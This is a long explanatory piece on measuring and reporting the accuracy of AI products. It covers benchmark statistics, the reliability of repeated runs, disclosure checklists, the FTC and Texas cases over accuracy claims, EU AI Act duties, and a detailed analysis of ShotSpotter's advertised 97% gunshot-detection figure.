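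log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model with an ability of 3.5 has a 97% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (0). That chance falls to 82% on a hard question with a difficulty of 2 and rises to 99.6% on an easy one with a difficulty of −2.

NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as a plain average, with narrower intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar gain in precision from a comparison of human and AI reviewers of scientific papers. In a simple paired analysis, the difference in correctness between the top-rated human and GPT-5.2 was borderline,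 with a 4.6% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. In a mixed model, the probability was below 0.1%. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed. Evaluators should check those they can against the data before relying on the narrower interval.

The people who wrote GPQA-Diamond's questions labelled them by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. The typical estimated difficulty for the 22 models was almost the same at each level NIST compared. Either different questions are hard for the models than for people, or the writers misjudged how hard their questions were.

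In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first explanation. They wrote simple prompts, such as one that asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave them to both people and models. Across 19 kinds of task, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but was among the tasks on which the models were least accurate. If a company asks its staff to sort test cases into easy and hard, the two groups may therefore be a poor guide to which cases its product will get right.

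### Running the same test again

Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and judgments of whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. The argument questions were more similar in difficulty, and the models were more likely to answer the same question differently on another try.

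Testers can reduce the second kind of variation by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, variation in each model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Repeats are therefore worthwhile in a paired comparison.

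Repeated runs also measure how consistent a product is, which customers notice. Two products can each be right on 97% of tasks, but one always fails the same 3% while the other has a 3% chance of failing any task on any try. If each task is run five times, the first product gets all five right on 97% of tasks and the second on only 86%. Staff can learn which tasks to keep away from the first product, but they can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

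Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The conference version covers 15 models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the study, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran each task five times. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong reference labels.

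Each task's score was (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of successful runs, and the overall score was the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

This measure of consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The researchers had removed most of the models' usual randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the score. The study used one software setup for each benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample. An agent that completed 21 of them would score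 81%, with an interval from 62% to 91%, and repeating the same 26 tasks can't make the sample more representative.

Newer models are steadier on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times. From those runs they estimated how often a model would be right on one try, on four tries at the same prompt, and on all 16 tries at a group of four prompts:

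| Model | One try | All 4 tries at one prompt | All 16 tries at a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all four tries right on about 91% of prompts. It did so on 97.5%, so it mostly fails the same few prompts every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that a model always failed and half from inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model got wrong, so all of these scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday questions.

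The top two models are half a point apart on one try, well within the margin of ±1.5 points on each score. They are 5.5 points apart in the last column, but the margins there are ±4.3 and ±5.2, so that gap could also be due to chance if the scores came from separate tests. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison might show a real difference between them.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot-testing project, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful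 of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent.

Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions come to 1,540 answers per chatbot. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, those 1,540 would measure overall accuracy only about as precisely as 43 independent answers, so the design is much better suited to revealing inconsistency than to measuring overall accuracy. An answer can also change from one day to the next because the company updated the chatbot or the facts changed, rather than by chance.

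### What more cases cannot fix

The intervals in this section are valid only if the labels are right, the cases are new to the product, and the cases are a fair sample of those it will be used on. If any of these conditions isn't met, a larger test narrows the interval but leaves it around the wrong number.

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a product that scores 9,700 out of 10,000 could have a true accuracy as low as 92%, far below the interval. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on 753 leaked rows, which gives an interval from 98.8% to 99.9%, but that interval doesn't apply to new rows. Workado's model scored 98.2% on research abstracts. Even if the test had used only 500 abstracts, the interval would have stayed above 96%, far higher than the model's accuracy on other kinds of text.

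Testers can estimate some of these errors separately, but chance affects those estimates too. If the essay company rechecks 100 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the rule of three still allows for 3% of all its labels to be wrong, which is as large as the error rate it advertises.

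## What to publish beside the figure, and what the law asks

Apart from the confidence interval, most checks on an accuracy figure need facts that only the tester has, such as who wrote the essays and whether the developers had already worked with them. If the seller withholds those facts, the buyer has to trust the percentage.

### What a usable claim includes

| What the seller publishes | What a reader can then check |
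|---|---|
| Product version, threshold and other settings | Whether the tested product is the one on sale |
| The task, and what counts as one case | Whether 97% refers to words, steps or finished jobs |
| Who or what supplied the labels, and how often labellers agreed | How far wrong labels could have moved the score |
| Where the test cases came from, and their dates | How closely they resemble the reader's own cases |
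| How the testers kept them apart from development, and how many versions they tried on them | Whether leakage or a lucky pick raised the score |
| Cases left out or unanswered, with reasons | Whether the percentage covers all cases or only the convenient ones |
| The two-by-two table at the threshold the product ships with | Both kinds of error, and the baseline |
| Prevalence in the test and, if anyone knows it, in use | How often a flag will be right for a customer |
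| Results for groups chosen in advance, with counts | Whether the average hides a group the product fails |
| The interval, and what it allows for | How far chance could have moved the figure |
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | Who could have made flattering choices |

If a seller will publish only one of these, it should be the two-by-two table. From its four counts, which fit on one line, a reader can calculate the number of cases, the test's prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity.

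The name of the measure belongs beside the number, because even well-informed readers mix measures up. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group unconnected to the software company Epic, described AUCs as accuracy figures to the FTC. It said that Epic had marketed its sepsis model as 76% to 83% accurate and that a later study put the figure closer to 63%.

### "97% accurate", rewritten

For the invented essay detector, an honest version might read:

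> Version 2.3 of the detector, at its default threshold of 50, correctly sorted 970 of 1,000 complete English essays into AI-written and human. It missed 15 of 500 AI essays (3%, 95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%) and wrongly flagged 15 of 500 human ones (3%, interval 1.5% to 5.8%). Fifty students at four schools wrote the human essays under supervision in early 2026, ten each. Two chatbots wrote the AI essays and nobody edited them, so these figures don't cover essays that a student and a chatbot wrote together. The test and development data share no students or prompts, but they came from the same schools. Ten of the students were writing in a second language, and their 100 essays received seven of the 15 false flags. At a school where 5% of essays are AI-written, about 63% of flags would be right. At a school where 1% are, about 25% would be. Company staff ran the test once, in May 2026, and left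 out no essay after seeing the results. Nobody outside the company has repeated it.

The interval for human essays is wider because each student wrote ten. Assuming a within-student correlation of 0.1, the 500 essays are equivalent to about 263 independent ones. The false positive rate is 7% for second-language writers and 2% for the other students. Ten second-language writers are too few to confirm this difference, so the company should test more before it sells the tool to a language school.

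### What a buyer should ask

Few sellers publish this much, so a buyer usually has to ask. It makes sense to start with the questions whose answers could change the figure most. The order here is a rough judgement; a language school, for example, would ask about groups first.

1. What were the test cases, and how do they differ from mine? Workado's detector was about 24 points less accurate, at best, on other writing than on research abstracts.
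2. How many cases fell into each cell of the two-by-two table, at the threshold you ship with? A seller who has tested the product should have these four numbers to hand, so a refusal is informative. The buyer can use them to work out the precision at their own prevalence.
3. Which cases did you leave out, and how did you count the ones the product didn't answer? Declining the hard ones can make a product look much better.
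4. Who decided the right answers? A reply that no customer complained is a bad sign.
5. How did you check that the developers hadn't used the test cases, or others from the same people? "How" works better than "whether", because many teams with leakage don't know they have it. The buyer should also ask how many versions the team scored on the test.
6. Which groups did you look at separately, and how many cases did each have?
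7. Who ran the test, and can I read their report? An in-house test on the right material may be worth more than an outsider's test on the wrong material, so this question comes last.

A buyer can learn more from a trial on its own cases than from any of the answers. A school, for example, can collect 300 essays that students wrote under supervision, one per student, and run them through the detector. If the false positive rate is 3%, the tool should flag about nine. If it flags none, the rate is probably 1% or less, by the rule of three. But EPIC argues that the average consumer has no way to test a company's claims about AI, and that is probably true of someone paying for a month's subscription.

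### Reporting standards

Medical researchers have a detailed checklist for reporting such tests. They needed one because, according to *TRIAGE*, papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit how the researchers chose the threshold and handled missing data, how subgroups fared, how uncertain the results are and where the data came from. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends an older checklist, STARD 2015, with 18 new or modified items. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process for STARD-AI.

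Researchers who follow the STARD-AI checklist state who labelled the data, how experienced the labellers were, which software version was tested, and whether the threshold was fixed in advance. They also report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and which other conditions the remaining patients had, which would reveal spectrum bias. Other items on the checklist cover the two-by-two table, confidence intervals, commercial interests, and whether the data represent the people the tool is meant for. A seller of essay detectors could use most of the checklist with little change.

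However, no item in the checklist specifically covers agreement between labellers, or whether the same patients appear in both the development and test data. Researchers can also leave items blank. One team filled in a copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a study of a diagnostic tool that analyses sound. They gave a location in the paper for 39 of the 48 entries and left nine empty, including the planned sample size, any analysis of errors and bias, funding, commercial interests and access to the data. Some of those may not have applied, but a reader can see from the blanks what to ask about. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* adds that STARD-AI's length may put researchers off, and that its effect depends on whether journals and regulators adopt it.

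Standards for other kinds of product are less advanced. ISO/IEC 4213, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, will cover how to measure the performance of AI that classifies, predicts quantities, groups similar items or makes recommendations. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed it and a standard on evaluating language software as under development in July 2026.

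For language models, the nearest equivalent is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. It covers choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it as a first public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and guidance issued in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still links to the draft. Sellers can follow the draft now, with NIST AI 800-3 for the statistics, but the advice may change.

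### US law: evidence before the claim

In the United States, a seller needs evidence for an accuracy claim when it makes the claim. The FTC can therefore challenge a figure without proving it false, on the grounds that the seller lacked adequate support for it.

Its case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security systems, included both kinds of allegation. IntelliVision had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". According to the FTC, the first claim was false or misleading and the company had no evidence for the second. The company had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. *Face Value*, an account of the case by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, adds that the software fell outside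 the top 100 in NIST's tests and that its error rates differed between demographic groups. Anyone who knew of those tests could have checked the claim about the market, even though it contained no number.

The FTC's order, finalized in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its software is, or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also bars the company from making any claim about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* reports that the order defines this as testing done objectively by qualified people, using methods that experts in the field generally accept as accurate and reliable. Each violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

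That definition doesn't specify how many faces a test needs or whose faces they should be. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard of evidence for AI claims as still developing and likely to include information about how the company trained and tested the model. The Workado order binds only Workado, but other sellers could use its list of required records as a guide.

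States can act too. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose product drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These two limits are equal. The attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

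A rate like this depends on what counts as severe. Suppose one summary in 100 contains an error. If the company classes one error in 1,000 as severe, its rate is 1 per 100,000. A hospital that classes one error in ten as severe gets a rate of 1 per 1,000 from the same summaries, which is 100 times as high.

A severe-error rate below 1 per 100,000 summaries is also hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A company could use software to search for errors instead, but it would need to know what share of the errors the software finds.

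Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Under the five-year agreement, it must define any measure it advertises and explain how it calculates that measure or, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes, have a third party substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it trained its products on, what the products are for, and which misuses make errors more likely. The company told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had reported its rate accurately, and that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations, not whether its products were safe. Neither news report gives the rate that Texas thought was correct, so outsiders can't tell whether the advertised figure was wrong, or by how much.

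### EU law: accuracy in the instructions

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, among other things, any known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Neither article sets a minimum percentage or specifies which measure to use.

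These duties cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit as examples. An essay detector might be high-risk if a university used it to decide exam results, but a detector for marketers, like Workado's, probably wouldn't be.

The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as exam scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

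Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had agreed to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well, and to deal with any remaining comments in the next version.

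The standard on accuracy is at an early stage. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft with terms, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of its own project for this part (*AI trustworthiness framework*). If the standard isn't ready by December 2027, providers will have to choose their own measures and justify them without the presumption of conformity.

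Even then, a buyer may not see the declared accuracy until the instructions arrive with the product. The essay company could put "97% accurate" on its website and the two error rates only on page 12 of a manual, so buyers should ask for the manual before paying.

### Why sellers publish so little

Sellers have reasonable objections to long disclosures. Buyers read short claims, and the honest paragraph about the essay detector is nearly 200 words long. A company that prints it beside a rival's "99% accurate" may lose the sale to a worse product. But a short claim can give more information than a single percentage. "In our test, it wrongly flagged 3 in 100 student essays and missed 3 in 100 unedited chatbot essays" fits on a web page, with a link to the rest. A rule requiring every seller to disclose this would also keep the first to do so from being at a disadvantage.

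Publishing a test can make it useless, because developers can then train on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises keeping the questions or answers private. Publishing students' essays or patients' scans also raises privacy problems. A seller can still publish counts, dates, sources and methods without releasing any test cases, and an outside auditor can inspect the cases in confidence. Deciding how much to disclose about a product's weaknesses is harder. If the essay company reports exactly which kinds of rewriting its detector misses, teachers will know when not to rely on it, but students can use the same information to get past it. The company could publish the miss rate for rewritten essays without saying which kinds of rewriting work.

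Many tasks also have no agreed measure. Pieces said in its own defence that no industry-wide scale existed for the severity of errors in hospital summaries. The same product can also need different measures for different customers. The International Network gives the example of hiring software, where one firm may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out unqualified ones. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) therefore offers a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals, rather than a fixed measure for everyone.

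This is a good argument against a law that would impose one percentage on every product, but a weaker one for leaving a measure undefined, because only the seller can explain a scale it invented. The Texas agreement let Pieces keep its severity scale if it either published the definition and the method of calculation or had a third party back up the claim.

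## A worked case: the 97% claim for a gunshot detector

SoundThinking, an American company, sells police forces a system called ShotSpotter that listens for gunfire. It advertises the system as 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Several cities have published their own records of what officers found after an alert, so outsiders can check this claim more thoroughly than most.

### What the company measured

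ShotSpotter's sensors around a neighbourhood pick up loud, sudden sounds. Software discards the ones that clearly aren't gunfire and works out where the others came from. Employees then listen to each remaining recording, look at the shape of the sound wave, and either send the police an alert or dismiss the sound, ideally within a minute of the shot. The 97% figure therefore applies to the software and employees working together.

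The figure is based on audits that the company commissioned from a consulting firm, Edgeworth Economics. According to the firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), the system sent 270,367 alerts in 2022 and was 97.63% accurate. Edgeworth recalculated this percentage from the company's records, which include an error only if a police force reported it and the company agreed after reviewing the report.

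Four kinds of mistake count as errors: an alert when there was no gunfire, gunfire that the system detected but dismissed, gunfire that it didn't detect, and a location more than 25 metres off. Edgeworth doesn't publish the number of each, but it puts false alerts at 0.36%. If both percentages are shares of all alerts, the company recorded about 6,400 errors in 2022, of which only about 970 were false alerts.

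### Who decided that an alert was right

Nobody confirmed most of the alerts. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, a rebuttal to a police reform group, explains that police forces normally report errors rather than confirm alerts. An alert therefore counts as correct if officers find shell casings, find nothing and move on, or find a burnt-out firework and don't tell the company.

New York's police keep a record of what officers found. In June 2024 the city's chief financial officer published the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which covers 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They could not settle the other 771. The share of correct alerts depends almost entirely on how one labels those 771:

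| Label for the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Correct alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 122 of 940 | 13% |
| Half of them gunfire | about 508 of 940 | 54% |
| Left out of the count | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| All gunfire | 893 of 940 | 95% |

These percentages are precision, the share of flags that are right. SoundThinking's method is close to the last row but more favorable to the system, because an unfounded alert counts as an error only if the police also report it to the company. Even in the last row, 5% of alerts were false, ten times the advertised 0.5%. The 95% interval runs from 3.8% to 6.6%, so chance can't explain the difference. However, June 2023 in New York may not be typical of other places and times.

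The true share of alerts that were gunfire could also be lower than 13%, because the police count a 911 call about a shooting as confirmation, and a caller can mistake a firework for a gun. In the other months the auditors examined, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

### Does real gunfire leave evidence?

New York's police object that an unconfirmed alert may well have been a real shooting. Revolvers don't eject casings, people who fire from a car leave the casings inside it, and most alerts come in the evening or early morning, when officers can't easily see footage from private cameras. The police add that detectives sometimes confirm a shooting later, but the department doesn't track how often.

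This is a good reason not to count all 771 as false, but it doesn't justify counting them as correct. If officers find evidence at half of all real shootings, the 122 confirmed alerts imply 244 real ones, or 26% of the total. If they find it at a quarter, the share is 52%. The share would reach 95% only if officers found evidence at about one real shooting in seven, even though a single witness or 911 call counts as evidence.

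Another estimate uses a statistic that the company itself cites. In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) cites a police report that 75% to 80% of shooting incidents in New York go unreported to 911. In June 2023, 89 of the confirmed alerts had a matching 911 call. The estimate assumes that police confirmed every alert with a matching call, as the Comptroller's definition implies, and that those 89 were the 20% to 25% of real incidents that somebody reported. The system would then have detected between 356 and 445 real incidents, or 38% to 47% of its alerts. Edgeworth quotes a Brookings Institution report that puts the unreported share at 88%, which would raise the share of real alerts to 79%. But that report is based on ShotSpotter data, and if the researchers treated every alert as gunfire, false alerts would have inflated the unreported share.

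The letter also links to recordings of five alerts that the police never confirmed, and argues that anyone can hear that they are gunshots. They may be, but the company chose the five recordings, so they show at most that some unconfirmed alerts are real. A random sample of 100 would have been far more informative.

A 2021 report by Chicago's Inspector General, *Chicago Police Departments Use ShotSpotter Technology*, counted 50,176 alerts, of which 41,830 had a recorded outcome. Officers found evidence of a gun offence in 4,556 cases. That is 9.1% of all alerts, the figure the report gives, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. By that standard, no alert could be counted as a false alarm.

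Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* criticizes the MacArthur study for using the lack of a police report to measure the system's accuracy. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Edgeworth's own audits, which treat the lack of a complaint as a sign that the alert was correct.

Evidence from a smaller city supports the police's point up to a limit. Fayetteville in North Carolina hired researchers at Duke University to evaluate its first 18 months with ShotSpotter. Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, counted an alert as confirmed if officers recorded any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or case report. That was true of 137 of the 204 alerts with a matching 911 call (67%) but only 183 of the 771 without one (24%). (The second total matches New York's 771 by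 coincidence.)

If officers found evidence at 67% of all real shootings, about 272 of the alerts without a call, or 35%, were real. The true share could be higher, because a single shot that nobody reports probably leaves less evidence than a gunfight that wakes the neighbors. Gettleman and Kendall conclude that their data can't establish how accurate the alerts are.

Police opened an incident report for 17.8% of alerts that came without a 911 call, and for 18.0% of 911 calls that came without an alert. In Kansas City, ShotSpotter reports were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be classed as unfounded, according to the National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*. On this evidence, an alert alone is about as reliable as a 911 call, or slightly less.

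### Edgeworth's check on silent clients

Some police forces rarely report errors, so Edgeworth Analytics tested whether this affected the accuracy figures in its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022). When it removed the tenth of clients that reported least, accuracy fell from 97.79% to 97.26% for 2021 and from 97.39% to 96.65% for 2019. In a second test, it assumed that the clients that reported least had reported as often as a client at the tenth percentile, and that every extra report was a real error. Accuracy again fell by less than a percentage point.

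The check works if a few clients leave errors unreported and the rest report theirs, but not if nearly all clients report few. Suppose ten cities each receive 1,000 alerts, 200 of them false. Nine cities report five false alerts each and the tenth reports none. The reported rate is 0.45%, and removing the silent city raises it to 0.5%, while the true rate is 20% in both cases. Accuracy also never rose in Edgeworth's results when the quiet clients were removed, which is consistent with under-reporting. It would be better to check the few clients that investigate and report most thoroughly.

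SoundThinking argues that police have a financial reason to report errors, because its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy and its fees fall if it misses that target. This incentive is weak for a force satisfied with the system, since each report takes staff time and a handful of reports won't bring the score below 90%. Campaign Zero, the reform group, says Chicago reported no false alerts during six months of 2021. The company rejects the group's criticism of the audit but doesn't give a different number for Chicago.

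### New cases, but no test set

Leakage is less of a problem for this claim. Every alert comes from a sound made after the company built that version of the system, so the developers can't have trained on it. The company uses clients' reports to improve the product, but the next month's sounds are still new to the updated system.

Measuring accuracy in live use doesn't produce a fixed set of sounds with known answers, so outsiders can't rerun the test and rivals can't try their own detectors on it. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), three computer scientists, object that the company has never reported false positive and false negative rates under realistic conditions, and that error reports from customers can't replace testing. A law review article, *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), similarly criticizes the lack of validation tests. When Campaign Zero raised the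 same point, SoundThinking cited the disputed 97% figure from Edgeworth. It also said that its reviewers must identify gunfire with 99% accuracy to complete their training, but it didn't describe the recordings they train on.

### How New York's contract rewards false alerts

The company doesn't count gunfire indoors, outside the coverage area or from very small-calibre weapons, because the system isn't designed to detect it. That is reasonable, but the company decides which error reports fall into these categories, and the audits don't give the number it rejected. (Both audits put the calibre limit at 25mm, the size of a cannon shell. New York's contract has .25 calibre, about 6mm.)

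New York's contract sets a target of 90% for each borough, using this formula:

score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

In February 2022 the system published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5. Its score was 105 / 135, or 78%. If it had sent 100 more alerts, all of them false, its score would have been 205 / 235, or 87%. If it had sent 165 more instead of 100, it would have reached the target. If the company had instead identified 50 of the original alerts as false and held them back, its score would have dropped to 55 / 85, or 65%.

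The formula would equal sensitivity only if every alert were real. It counts alerts without confirmation but counts a missed shooting only if police have confirmed it. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or dismissed shootings, for a score of 88%. If police had confirmed 20% of those alerts, the highest monthly share the auditors found across the city, the score using only confirmed shootings would be 304 / (304 + 213), or 59%.

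Missed shootings are also hard to count, because the police usually learn of them from a 911 call or a patrol. If 75% to 80% of gunfire goes unreported, as the company says, the detector could have missed 120 to 150 shootings in February, including the 30 known misses. The score would then be 41% to 47%, even if every alert is counted as real.

SoundThinking describes a different formula in its reply to Campaign Zero, one that does penalize false alerts:

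score = 1 − (false alerts + missed gunfire) / (alerts + missed gunfire)

With this formula, false alerts lower the score only if the police report them. If there had been 100 more false alerts in Manhattan and the police had reported them all, the score would have fallen from 78% to 45%. If they had reported none, the score would have risen to 87%, as in New York's version.

The company's letter lists only about $90,757 in penalties for missing the target from January 2022 to June 2024, on a contract worth more than $7 million a year. Manhattan's scores were above 90% in every month of the first half of 2023. The company had moved and replaced sensors there, which may well have helped, but a larger number of alerts could also raise the score without any improvement in detection.

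### What the 0.5% is a share of

A false positive rate is usually the share of truly negative cases that a system wrongly flags. For a gunshot detector, the negative cases are all the bangs that weren't gunfire, such as fireworks, backfiring cars and building work. SoundThinking's 0.5% is instead the share of published alerts that police later reported as false, so the closest standard measure is 1 minus precision.

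A hypothetical month shows how much these figures can differ. The sensors pick up 10,000 sounds, of which 1,000 are gunfire. The system sends 1,000 alerts, of which 800 are correct and 200 are false, and it misses the other 200 gunfire sounds. The police report five of the false alerts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as usually defined | (800 + 8,800) / 10,000 | 96% |
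| False positive rate, as usually defined | 200 / 9,000 | 2.2% |
| Share of alerts that are false | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Share of alerts that police report as false | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |

A company could truthfully publish the first and last rows while one alert in five sent officers to a false alarm. The usual accuracy is high because most sounds aren't gunfire and the system correctly dismisses nearly all of those. SoundThinking's 97% doesn't count correctly dismissed sounds, so it isn't the usual accuracy either.

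### Tests with real guns

When testers fire a gun themselves, they know the right answer. The National Institute of Justice's *Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* describes such a test in Redwood City, California, in June 1997. Researchers fired blanks at 32 randomly chosen locations, with the type of weapon also chosen at random. An early version of the system detected nearly 80% of the shots, but its performance varied by weapon:

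| Weapon | Share of test shots detected |
|---|---|
| Shotgun | 90% |
| Pistol | 77% |
| Assault rifle | 63% |

The overall figure therefore depends on which guns are fired as well as where. The company blamed its missed shootings in Manhattan on noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem. The system can do much worse in one neighbourhood even if its national average is 97%.

In December 2018, police in Pittsburgh fired three guns from nine positions for the company. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) uses the recordings to measure how closely the system can locate a shot, not whether it can tell a shot from a firework. Calhoun writes in *ShotSpotter Sample Live Fire Test Data* that the company also uses live fire to check that it has installed enough sensors. The company could publish each test's detection rate by city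 and weapon, although a test with only gunshots can't measure false alarms.

### A study that would settle it

Chance is the least of the problems with the 97.63%. With 270,367 alerts, the usual 95% interval is only 0.06 points either way.

Measuring sensitivity would take live fire at random times and places, in several cities, without the company's reviewers knowing a test was under way. If the system detected 90% of 300 shots, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. The testers should report results by weapon and neighbourhood.

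False alarms are harder to measure because people have to label real street sounds. The testers could take a random sample of about 1,000 alerts and a second sample of sounds that the system dismissed. The sampling would cover the whole year, including Independence Day and New Year's Eve, when fireworks are common. Independent acoustic experts would label each sound without knowing whether the system had published it. The testers would mix in recordings of known gunshots and fireworks to measure the experts' error rates, and correct the results for them. For some alerts, cameras or a thorough daylight search could provide evidence besides sound. The testers should decide in advance how to treat sounds that nobody can identify and, if many remain, publish the range of possible results.

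A city could narrow the range sooner and more cheaply by reviewing shootings caught on video and counting how often the first officers on the scene found other evidence. After leaving out confirmations that rested on video alone, New York could use that rate to turn its 13% into a rough estimate of the share of alerts that were for real gunfire.

### Decisions in 2026

Cities are still buying gunshot detectors without such a study. Detroit's council narrowly renewed its contract in June 2026 (Kinchen, 2026, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*).

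Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and is now choosing a replacement from nine bidders, including SoundThinking. In October 2026 the city announced that it would test detection systems in six police districts, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims" (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). The tests were to begin within two weeks, but the city then changed its plan (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*). In November, Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reported that the tests could start in early 2027.

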